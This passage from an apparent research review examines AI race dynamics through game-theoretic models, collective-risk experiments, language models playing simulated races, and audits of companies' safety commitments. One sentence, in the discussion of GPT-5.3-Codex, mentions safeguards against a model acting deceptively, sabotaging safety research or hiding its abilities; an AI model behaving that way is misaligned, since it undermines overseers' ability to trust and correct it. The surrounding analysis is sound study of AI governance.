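This condition is easier to satisfy with more trust (a higher p), a larger benefit from mutual cooperation (a higher a), a smaller loss for a developer left cooperating alone (a higher b), a smaller reward for exploiting a rival (a lower c), or a worse result when nobody cooperates (a lower d). In the assurance game above, raising the payoff from holding back alone from 0 to 0.5 lowers the confidence a developer needs from 1/2 to 1/3. Cutting the payoff from racing alone from 2 to 1 has the same effect.

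Outsiders can bring about several of these changes even if developers are no more willing to hold back. Legal liability and fines make it less profitable to exploit a careful rival. Customers who pay more for safe products reduce what a developer loses by being careful when its rivals are not. Companies can try to build trust themselves by being open about their intentions and actions, though Askell and colleagues warn that distrust can reinforce itself as easily as trust can.

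They are more hopeful about repeated dealings than about a single choice, because a developer that cheats can expect retaliation later. But they add that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single choice. That qualification has become more important since 2019. If recursive self-improvement makes a few weeks' head start decisive, a cheated rival may have no chance to retaliate while it still matters.

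### When pledges and penalties work

The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and co-authors dropped the assumption that developers calculate their best strategy. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing well and the modeller works out which strategies spread. Their series of race models began with *To regulate or not* (2019). In its version with many teams, if other people find out that a team's work is unsafe, they do not use its products and the team earns nothing from them.

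The later version in Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, has two teams that develop a technology over many rounds. A safe team pays a cost in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. The first to finish takes a large prize. If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the model has three zones:

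- Below a 33% risk of disaster, unsafe development spreads and is also better for the teams as a group.
- Between 33% and 78%, unsafe development spreads although the teams would do better as a group if all were safe.
- Above 78%, safe development spreads without any help.

A one-in-three chance of disaster counts as low here because a disaster harms only the teams that took the risk. If it also harmed the public, safety would be better for society even at much lower levels of risk. The zones therefore describe the teams' interests, not how much risk a government should allow.

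An earlier paper from the group, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), examined sanctions and rewards. Penalizing all unsafe work can reduce it in the middle zone, but penalties that are severe and easy to impose also suppress unsafe work in the low-risk zone, where it benefits the teams. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only in the middle zone if it knew the risk in advance, which it generally does not.

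Han and colleagues therefore let teams choose whether to pledge. A pledge takes effect only if both teams make it, and a penalty slows down any team that breaks it. Teams that refuse to pledge may develop unsafely without punishment. In the low-risk zone, most teams stay out. In the lower part of the middle zone, the most successful strategy is to pledge, keep the pledge, punish cheats, and develop unsafely against anyone who refuses. The last part matters because it removes any advantage from staying out. When penalties are weak, some teams pledge and cheat. Enforcement by an outside institution gives similar results.

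Teams in this model choose whether to join a commitment, but a team that joins cannot escape the penalty for breaking it, and it restrains itself only towards others that have joined. Most public promises by AI companies have neither feature, so the success of commitments in the model is not evidence that such promises will hold. The model also greatly simplifies how teams behave. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of the group's work, acknowledges that the race models allow only the extremes of safe and unsafe development.

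### When rivals can watch and respond

Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model a race as it unfolds. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms each improve their technology until they choose to stop, after which they cannot restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Each advance of the frontier risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Beyond a certain point, this risk outweighs the profit from further progress, and each firm prefers to stop if the other does.

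If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond that point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and have no reason to carry on alone. If the rival notices only after a delay, the firm that stopped is meanwhile stuck with an ageing product while its rival advances and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race for ever and disaster is certain, even though each is willing to stop.

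Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm suspects its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster. When trust is high, two firms that are willing to stop are unlikely to race for ever.

At intermediate levels of trust, faster news of a rival's stop can keep both firms from stopping. In one numerical example, each firm gives its rival only about an 8% chance of being willing to stop, which can be enough to justify stopping because the alternative is ruin. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, the firms can still stop together on an expected date. If it arrives somewhat faster, each would rather keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping first and counting on the other to follow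 becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about 0.56 units. The units are abstract, so nobody can convert these delays into weeks for a real laboratory. But the example suggests that a modest improvement in monitoring could lead developers to wait for one another instead of stopping.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down, pause and start again. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and disaster threatens only when the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of that knowledge. At low risk, the firms race. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high risk, an all-out race is no longer an equilibrium. When the firms pace themselves, a leader whose capabilities are not too far ahead of safety knowledge waits for its rival to catch up, and the two then advance together as fast as safety knowledge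 allows.

Two thresholds for the hazard of racing separate these cases. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a share of the fastest possible development, α the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and β the rate at which they shrink with its rival's. Pacing becomes possible once the hazard reaches (1 − g)(α − β), and racing stops being an equilibrium above (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If g rises to 0.75, they fall to 0.25 and 0.5, assuming the hazard is constant. Faster safety research thus makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that waits for safety gives up less growth.

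The model also covers the lead a firm can gain by cheating. If a firm keeps new models inside the company for some time before release, it can race in secret and be well ahead by the time its rival responds. At intermediate risk, pacing may then survive only if this period of secrecy is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, such as staff from the evaluation organization METR, could shorten it by reporting on internal models. On this reasoning, Amodei's first step could make his second more likely to hold, but only if the evaluators' findings reach rivals quickly. Evaluators who report in confidence to the developer would leave its rivals as uncertain as before.

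### How strong the pull of competition might be

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three developers, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing developers reach that end point in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan took from the AI Futures Project. If a common rule set the same research effort for all three, at the level best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

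The difference arises because a developer deciding alone will delay another month only if that reduces the hazard 33 times as much as the three developers would require if they decided together. About nine-tenths of the required reduction comes from the developer's fear of losing the commercial prize to a rival. Most of the rest comes from its counting only a third of the hazard its own speed adds. The required reduction rises with the number of developers, and four of them would race as fast as the model permits.

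If one developer in this model cuts its research to the jointly best level, its rivals reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. This benefit depends on each developer adding its own share of danger. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, only the most advanced technology is dangerous, so a halt by the developer in second place would not directly reduce the risk.

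Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, and that the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed, will not slow the race. The conclusion about pledges is weaker than it looks, because Gan's developers fix their research effort once and cannot respond when a rival cheats. The model therefore excludes the kind of conditional restraint that Fudenberg and Koh found could last. The importance of the prize is also partly assumed, because Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would devote half their computing power to research. When the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the prize accounts for less than half of the extra risk on average.

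Gan's model offers some support for the rule in *AI 2040* that developers must publish their core algorithms. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, all would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. But any delay in publication would restore part of the race, and foreign rivals could also read the findings.

### What the models take for granted

Most of these models reward the developer that finishes first, and their conclusions depend on the size of the reward. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two countries choose between a moratorium and a race. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, so W is the winner's advantage. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. For evenly matched countries, a joint moratorium is worth 1 − W/2 to each. Racing would be worth only 0.85 even if it guaranteed victory,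 so a country can gain by breaking the moratorium only if W is more than 0.3.

Askell and colleagues point out that an actual race may have no finish, with companies competing forever to stay ahead, and that latecomers often do better than pioneers because they can learn from the pioneers' research and mistakes. If leads are short-lived, they are worth less, so a developer loses less by holding back. But close competition makes it more tempting to exploit a rival's pause, so the net effect is uncertain.

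The prospect of a large catastrophe does not guarantee restraint either, because danger deters a developer only to the extent that its own restraint would reduce the danger. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race however large the catastrophe would be. The worked example suggests that this can happen when a developer is sure that its rival will race and that the resulting disaster would hit them both equally. The disaster then lowers the developer's payoff by the same amount whether it races or not.

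Developers also disagree about how great the danger is, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models know it exactly. In the worked example, a developer that believes it would get x by racing alone will hold back only if p is at least 1/(4 − x). A developer that puts x at 2 needs 50% confidence in its rival, one that puts it at 2.5 needs 67%, and one that puts it above 3 will race whatever its rival does. So two developers with the same values and the same facts about each other can face different games because they interpret the safety evidence differently. One developer that is optimistic about the danger is enough to start a race, and a cautious developer may also race if it merely suspects that its rival is optimistic. Better evidence about the danger could therefore encourage restraint as much as better verification would.

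Finally, the models represent a company as a single decision-maker that pursues profit. Askell and colleagues use this as a worst case, since employees, managers and investors may also care about the harm their products do. Employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* while their companies went on competing, which suggests that a company's conduct need not reflect the wishes of many people in it. A company may also cheat unintentionally, for instance by spending too little on safety without foreseeing the result, and its rival may be unable to tell this from bad faith.

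### Which game are developers in?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh, who report the exchange in *Racing to Ruin*, take it to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did.

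The exchange fits an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma equally well. In both games, each developer prefers mutual restraint, with a payoff of 3, to a mutual race, with a payoff of 1. If its rivals had stopped and it could safely carry on, a developer would stop too in an assurance game but carry on in a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that intended to carry on would have good reason not to say so.

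Past conduct doesn't settle which game developers are in either. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months, and none did. Felstead attributes this to each laboratory's doubt that the others would follow. Developers in an assurance game would behave this way when p is low, but developers in a prisoner's dilemma would have ignored the letter too.

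No model can settle this, because the modeller chooses the payoffs. The answer may differ between companies, and it may change as AI models become more valuable or more dangerous. A planner who does not know the answer still has a reason to invest in fast verification, because in the worked example, detecting cheating within ten weeks makes restraint worthwhile in both games even when trust is quite low. If detection is likely to be slow, a plan that relies on conditional promises needs either developers who are in an assurance game or penalties for those who cheat.

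## Experiments and simulated races

Formal models of races assume that players can work out what is in their interest. Experimenters test this by having people play a game and paying them according to the result. The most relevant early experiments are about climate change, where each party saves money by leaving precautions to others, but all suffer if too few take them.

### Paying to avert a shared loss

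In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published an experiment on what they called a collective-risk dilemma. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, each member of a group of six received €40 and, in each of ten rounds, put €0, €2 or €4 of it into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the members kept whatever they had not paid in, and the experimenters spent the fund on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, the members lost their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game.

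Most groups missed the target. Even at a 90% risk, only five of ten groups reached it, and only barely, according to the news agency IPS. Some members had stopped paying in the hope that the others would make up the difference.

Some of the groups that failed had no financial reason to succeed. Someone who pays €2 in every round of a successful game goes home with €20. If nobody pays, each member goes home with an average of €36 at a risk of 10%, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. The 90% version is therefore the only one in which a group gains by paying, and it is an assurance game. If the other five pay €20 each, the sixth does best to pay €20 too, because the fund would otherwise fall short. If the others pay nothing, the sixth does best to pay nothing, because even €40 would not fill the fund. The groups that failed at 90% did worse than if nobody had paid, since their members had given up some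 of their money and still faced the same risk.

In the experiment in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. This kept cooperative players paying for longer when their group had fallen behind, but had no effect on determined free riders. If developers respond similarly, a public statement such as *Pacing the Frontier* could encourage companies that already want to slow down and have little effect on the rest.

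### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to pay. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, also tested groups that did not know. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made little difference, but uncertainty about the threshold that would trigger it made cooperation collapse. Later experiments had similar results. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups can coordinate to stay on the safe side of the threshold when they know where it is, but that catastrophe is "all but guaranteed" when they do not.

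A change to Milinski's game shows why. Suppose the risk of loss is still 90%, but the target is equally likely to be any amount between €60 and €180. If the six members have paid €20 each, the €120 fund has a 50% chance of being enough. One more euro from one member raises that chance by 1/120, which is worth 15 cents to that member and 90 cents to the group. If the member keeps the euro, it is worth 55 cents, because there is a 45% chance of losing it. So the member keeps it, although the group would gain if the member paid, and the assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma. Self-interested members will stop paying by the time the fund reaches about €74, which leaves an 88% chance of missing the target. The best total for the group would be about €143.

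A little uncertainty about the target does no harm. If the members knew it to within about €8 either way, each would still gain by paying enough to be certain of reaching it, provided that the others did too. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted such a dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and confirmed it in the laboratory, where groups cooperated when the uncertainty was small and failed when it was large.

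AI developers are probably well on the wrong side of that line. Nobody knows how capable a model must be before it could cause a catastrophe, or whether a single threshold exists. A developer that gives up its next model can therefore reasonably conclude that this one model would probably not have determined whether a catastrophe happened. Developers also disagree about how likely the possible thresholds are, and players cooperate especially badly when they do not know those odds.

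In these experiments, groups that know the threshold usually pay roughly what they pledged. Groups that do not know it pledge less than they propose and then pay less than they pledge. Even so, people cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none, so talk of an AI catastrophe may produce more restraint than talk of gradual harm.

Planners can respond by setting a limit themselves, as Alaga and Schuett do in their plan, where a failed test triggers a pause. An agreed limit gives developers something to coordinate on, but it deters them less than a known threshold would. In Milinski's game, any group that fell short faced a set risk of loss, as high as 90%. A developer that trains a model past an agreed limit faces only the losses that its rivals, its customers or a government impose.

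### Role-playing the race

Role-playing games about AI, unlike climate games, have a prize for finishing first, and they let players negotiate, spy and change their minds. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and technology companies over an imagined period of AI development. Its facilitators have drawn lessons from 43 games, which took almost 200 hours over four years.

Players consistently tried to accumulate researchers, computing power and data. When chip supplies were disrupted, AI development slowed but did not stop, and the situation became less stable. Players representing US companies often clashed with those representing US leaders over autonomous weapons, but they settled the matter by trading policy or resources. International agreements came up repeatedly, as did doubts about whether they would hold. These are facilitators' reflections on recurring patterns, so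 they don't show how often players slowed down. The only thing the facilitators describe as reliably slowing development is a shortage of chips, which is not evidence that players were willing to slow down.

The AI Futures Project has its own tabletop exercise, and its *About Us* page invites outsiders to run it or have the project run it for them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, played the AI in one session and described it in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Each half-hour round stood for a few months, during which the AI became more capable, including at training its successors. Adler noted that the exercise is limited because a person playing a superintelligence can only think of a person's plans.

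Another participant described a session based on a scenario like the project's Plan A. The US executive in it was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the players expected a real one to be, and led an international agreement to pause. The government brought about the slowdown because the designers had written it as willing to do so. Such a game can show what might go wrong during a pause, but it is not evidence that anyone would agree to one.

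### People in a simulated race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 completed the study. Each participant played a company racing against one anonymous competitor. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last.

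The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2. If the two tied, they split the prize. A winner, but not a loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development.

Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and those who took bigger gambles in a separate task did not take more risks in the race. The researchers added the 10% version later, after the first results differed from their model's predictions. The predictions below come from an evolutionary model in which successful strategies spread quickly.

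| Maximum risk of a setback | Unsafe choices the model predicted | Unsafe choices people made |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

People responded far less to danger than the model's players did. When the danger was at its 90% maximum, two always careless players could expect only about 7 points each, far less than two always careful ones, but more than half of all choices were still unsafe. A version of the model with much more random behaviour fits the data better, but mainly because it no longer predicts sharp changes.

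The rival's last move better predicted what a player would do. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had done so. Players seem to have matched their rivals' restraint as well as their recklessness. But this result comes from exploratory analysis, and a player's move depends on the whole history of the race, so the figure does not isolate the effect of a single move. The type of analysis that the researchers had registered in advance accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. It gives an estimate less than half as large, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

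The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When both had just played safe, players who were behind took more risks than players who were ahead. After a player's own unsafe move, this pattern disappeared or reversed, and in a simpler analysis players who were ahead took slightly more risks. The experiment therefore doesn't justify a plan that assumes a leading developer will be more careful than its rivals.

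### Language models in the same race

Researchers have also begun to use language models as players, which is cheaper than paying people. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven models play the race that Domingos and Han designed. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People chose it 56% of the time, but their play varied much more than the models'. The researchers sorted all the games into eleven typical patterns of play, and human players appeared in every one, while the two Claude models played almost entirely in two of them.

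These numbers measure how the models play a game under a particular set of instructions. They are not evidence of how Anthropic, Google or OpenAI would behave, so Claude's caution in the game does not suggest that Anthropic would be cautious.

The results of the simulated races may not even reflect a settled attitude in the models. When Pham and colleagues added a sentence describing the company's executive to races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano's rate of unsafe choices while in the lead ranged from 6% with the most cautious descriptions to 63% with the boldest. They also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. When the researchers showed it the immediate consequences of each choice, its rate of unsafe choices rose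 from 52% to 61%, although the rules had not changed. The seven models in the main comparison are mostly newer and may understand the race better, but their moves could look plausible even if they didn't.

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) added a regulator. Three copies of the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large, played a developer, a regulator and a user. The developer earned 4 if the user adopted its product, paid 0.5 to make the product safe, and lost 1.5 if it skipped this and the regulator was strict. With a trusting user, a developer that cares only about its payoff should therefore comply if it thinks the chance of a strict regulator is above one in three. But the regulator has to pay to be strict and earns a reward only if it catches a developer breaking the rules, so it has no reason to be strict if every developer complies.

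In single-round games, evolutionary theory mostly predicted that users would trust AI, developers would break the rules and regulators would let them. When GPT-4o played these roles, users usually withheld their trust, developers were divided, and regulators became stricter as the reward for catching offenders rose. Buscemi and colleagues then let users see the regulator's reputation before deciding whether to trust AI. This moved GPT-4o towards trust, strict enforcement and safe products, but Mistral Large towards low trust. Because the results depend on the model used, they don't yet support a conclusion about regulation. They would matter more directly if companies or agencies let AI agents make such decisions for them.

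### From small games to large companies

The percentages in these studies do not apply to companies. Participants in the race experiment stood to win a few pounds in about twenty minutes and were playing with money they had just been given. Larger sums could make people more careful or greedier, since the prize and the possible loss both grow. Executives can take advice, build a reputation over years and ask a government to step in. They also spend other people's money, so an executive who holds back a model has to justify the lost revenue to a board and investors, who may replace the executive with someone keener to compete. Milinski's players faced no risk of dismissal for being generous.

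The experiments also don't combine the two pressures AI developers face, competition for a prize and the risk of a shared disaster. Milinski's groups faced a shared disaster but had no prize to win from each other, while Domingos and Han's players competed for a prize but could not ruin each other through recklessness. Players in the role-playing games face both pressures, but nobody controls the conditions or pays the players for results.

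In the race experiment, each player saw the rival's choice after every round with complete accuracy, which is far better monitoring than any developer has of its competitors, but most choices were still unsafe. The players could not talk, sign an agreement or impose any penalty beyond copying the rival's move, so the result does not count against verification as part of a deal. It does suggest that letting developers watch each other will achieve little unless they have first agreed on what to watch for.

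The finding about thresholds is the most likely to hold for companies, because it follows from self-interest and not from anything peculiar to students or online volunteers. A company with shareholders is likely to pursue its self-interest more consistently than a volunteer does. If the finding does hold for them, research that narrows down where serious danger begins could make developers more willing to stop short of it, even if their values and their rivals stay the same.

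## Audits of voluntary commitments

AI companies have made many public promises about safety, and researchers have checked whether they kept some of them. This evidence is more direct than results from laboratory games because it concerns the companies themselves, but most of the promises cost far less to keep than a pause would.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have testers attack their models to find flaws (red-teaming), to share information about dangers with governments and each other, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it. The White House did not set up any monitoring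 or set a penalty for breaking a promise.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen signatories. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from their wording. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. News reports, leaks and outsiders' analyses did not count. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

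The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, and the other ten averaged 41%. For plans that depend on frontier developers, the top scores matter more than the average.

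| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' capabilities, limits and safety | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about dangers | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
| Use AI to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

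In the first row, companies whose models produce no audio or images got full credit for marking them. The eight companies whose models do produce them averaged 84%. The paper gives two averages for protecting weights, in the last row, because it gives the software company Palantir zero in one place and full credit in another. Protecting weights comes last either way, and at least ten companies scored zero on it.

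Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed their models for every risk the commitments list. They were also the only companies to earn the point for sharing non-public information with a government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

A high score does not show that a company changed its behaviour because of its promise. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices fitted the commitments better. A company that promises what it already does has not accepted a costly constraint, so even OpenAI's 83% is only modest evidence that frontier developers will accept one.

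### Which models the promises covered

The July 2023 commitments applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. A company could therefore release a model equal to GPT-4 without red-teaming it and still comply.

It is also unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date of each new release. If it meant July 2023, the promises would by now cover almost every leading model. If it meant the release date, they would bind only a company that was about to take the lead and would exempt a close follower, such as OpenAI after Anthropic announced Mythos.

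When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the commitments to cover models more powerful than the company's own best. This brought in companies behind the frontier, but a company still had no obligations when it released a model weaker than its best. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model, so some of their zeros may be for models that the July wording did not cover.

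### The Seoul frameworks

In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework stating how it would assess severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and what it would do if a model reached that level. The most demanding promise, quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below that level.

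The frameworks were due by 10 February 2025. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, reported that only six of the sixteen original signatories had publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Meta, xAI and Mistral were among the ten that had not. The Midas Project gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic.

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found no framework from Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai) in June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline. The companies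 with the most capable models did publish, although xAI's final version came six months late.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the commitments in the twelve published frameworks. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and the Emirati company G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, 24%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted its peers' best provision on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have promised much more without devising new provisions.

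The frameworks were weakest where a firm commitment would constrain the company. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. A company can therefore publish a framework, as it promised, without committing to much in it.

### The AI Safety Index

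The Future of Life Institute's index is broader. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale where a C is 2 and an A is 4.

| Company | White House commitments with public evidence, end of 2024 | Strength of safety framework, 2025 | AI Safety Index score, 2026 |
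|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google, including Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Did not sign | No framework | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | No framework | 0.87 |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | No framework | 0.47 |
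| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | 0.33 |

The columns measure different things, so a fall from one to the next does not mean a company got worse. The index is only partly about promises. Its 37 indicators include safety benchmark results, military work, and whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which no company had promised to do.

The Future of Life Institute rated Anthropic and Meta as having substantially implemented their Seoul frameworks, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. But Anthropic's rating is based on the company's own survey answer, and the institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual companies' claims.

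### Promises that change between audits

An auditor who checks a company only against its current framework will miss any promise the company has dropped. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) therefore compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, tracing 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Of the meaningful changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies also added more than 170 new commitments, and when those are included, weakenings made up just under half of all changes.

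For eight of the revisions, the company published some account of what it had changed. Readers of those accounts could not have identified 64% of the changes that mattered, or 30% if mentioning the general type of commitment affected counts as enough. They would have missed 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. The share they would have missed ranged from 57% at OpenAI to 86% at Microsoft, and xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions. When Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubling from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, it announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

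These figures leave out five revisions for which Anthropic published a copy with every change marked, so they make the company look less open than it is. Anthropic did not publish a marked copy of its largest revision. The figures also rest on one person's judgement, because Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and Zhu settled the disagreements alone. Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide anything, since the people who write such accounts may be more eager to describe what they have added.

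### Releases that outran the promises

Studies of whether companies follow their frameworks are much rarer than studies of what the frameworks say. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes this partly to the newness of the frameworks, the scarcity of public information and the lack of standard outside audits. The available evidence consists of a few cases that outsiders noticed.

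In July 2025 xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results. Its framework had committed it to sharing such results, according to Stelling and colleagues. Grok 4 also exceeded the thresholds for hacking ability in xAI's draft framework, and the final framework, published the next month, omitted them. If the draft was not binding, xAI had no framework in force five months after the Seoul deadline.

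The other case depends on what a promise meant. OpenAI's framework says the company will not release a model rated "high" for risk in a field such as cybersecurity without first putting safeguards in place, as Fortune (2026) reported when GPT-5.3-Codex came out in February 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as high in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in its safety report that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached the threshold, but was activating the associated safeguards anyway.

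The Midas Project replied that the framework also required safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have these in place. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that this interpretation was wrong. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report.

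OpenAI may well be right about what it intended, and it deserves some credit for applying safeguards when it was unsure that the model required them. But it published its clarification along with the model, when the stricter interpretation could have delayed a release. A rule does little to restrain a company that can decide what the rule means on the day it applies. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI broke a California law that requires companies to follow their own frameworks. The fine can be up to $1 million, which is about what OpenAI earned every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

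### When there is no public evidence

Wang and colleagues' 53% is the share of indicators for which they found public evidence. They acknowledge that a company can keep a promise without disclosing it, so companies may have done more than the figure shows. Only one of the eight White House commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. The figure may also be too generous, because the researchers accepted companies' own statements and gave credit for any constructive step. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

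The objection fails for public reporting, because the companies had promised to publish. The average score on that commitment was still only 64%, and five of the sixteen companies had published safety evaluations. The objection is much stronger for protecting model weights, since a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. But at least one company had given public evidence on each of the three indicators for that commitment, so security doesn't require total secrecy.

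Failure to disclose also matters when companies have kept their promises, because rivals cannot be reassured by compliance they cannot see. Low disclosure scores are therefore weak evidence of bad faith, but good evidence that the verification needed for conditional restraint does not yet exist.

Outsiders with access to confidential information could tell companies that keep their promises without publicizing it from those that break them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes such audits, and Anthropic and G42 have committed to commissioning outside reviews of their compliance, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). A review is a fairly small burden for a developer that is already keeping its word, so refusing one would be stronger evidence of a broken promise than saying nothing about compliance.

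### Does compliance fall as the cost rises?

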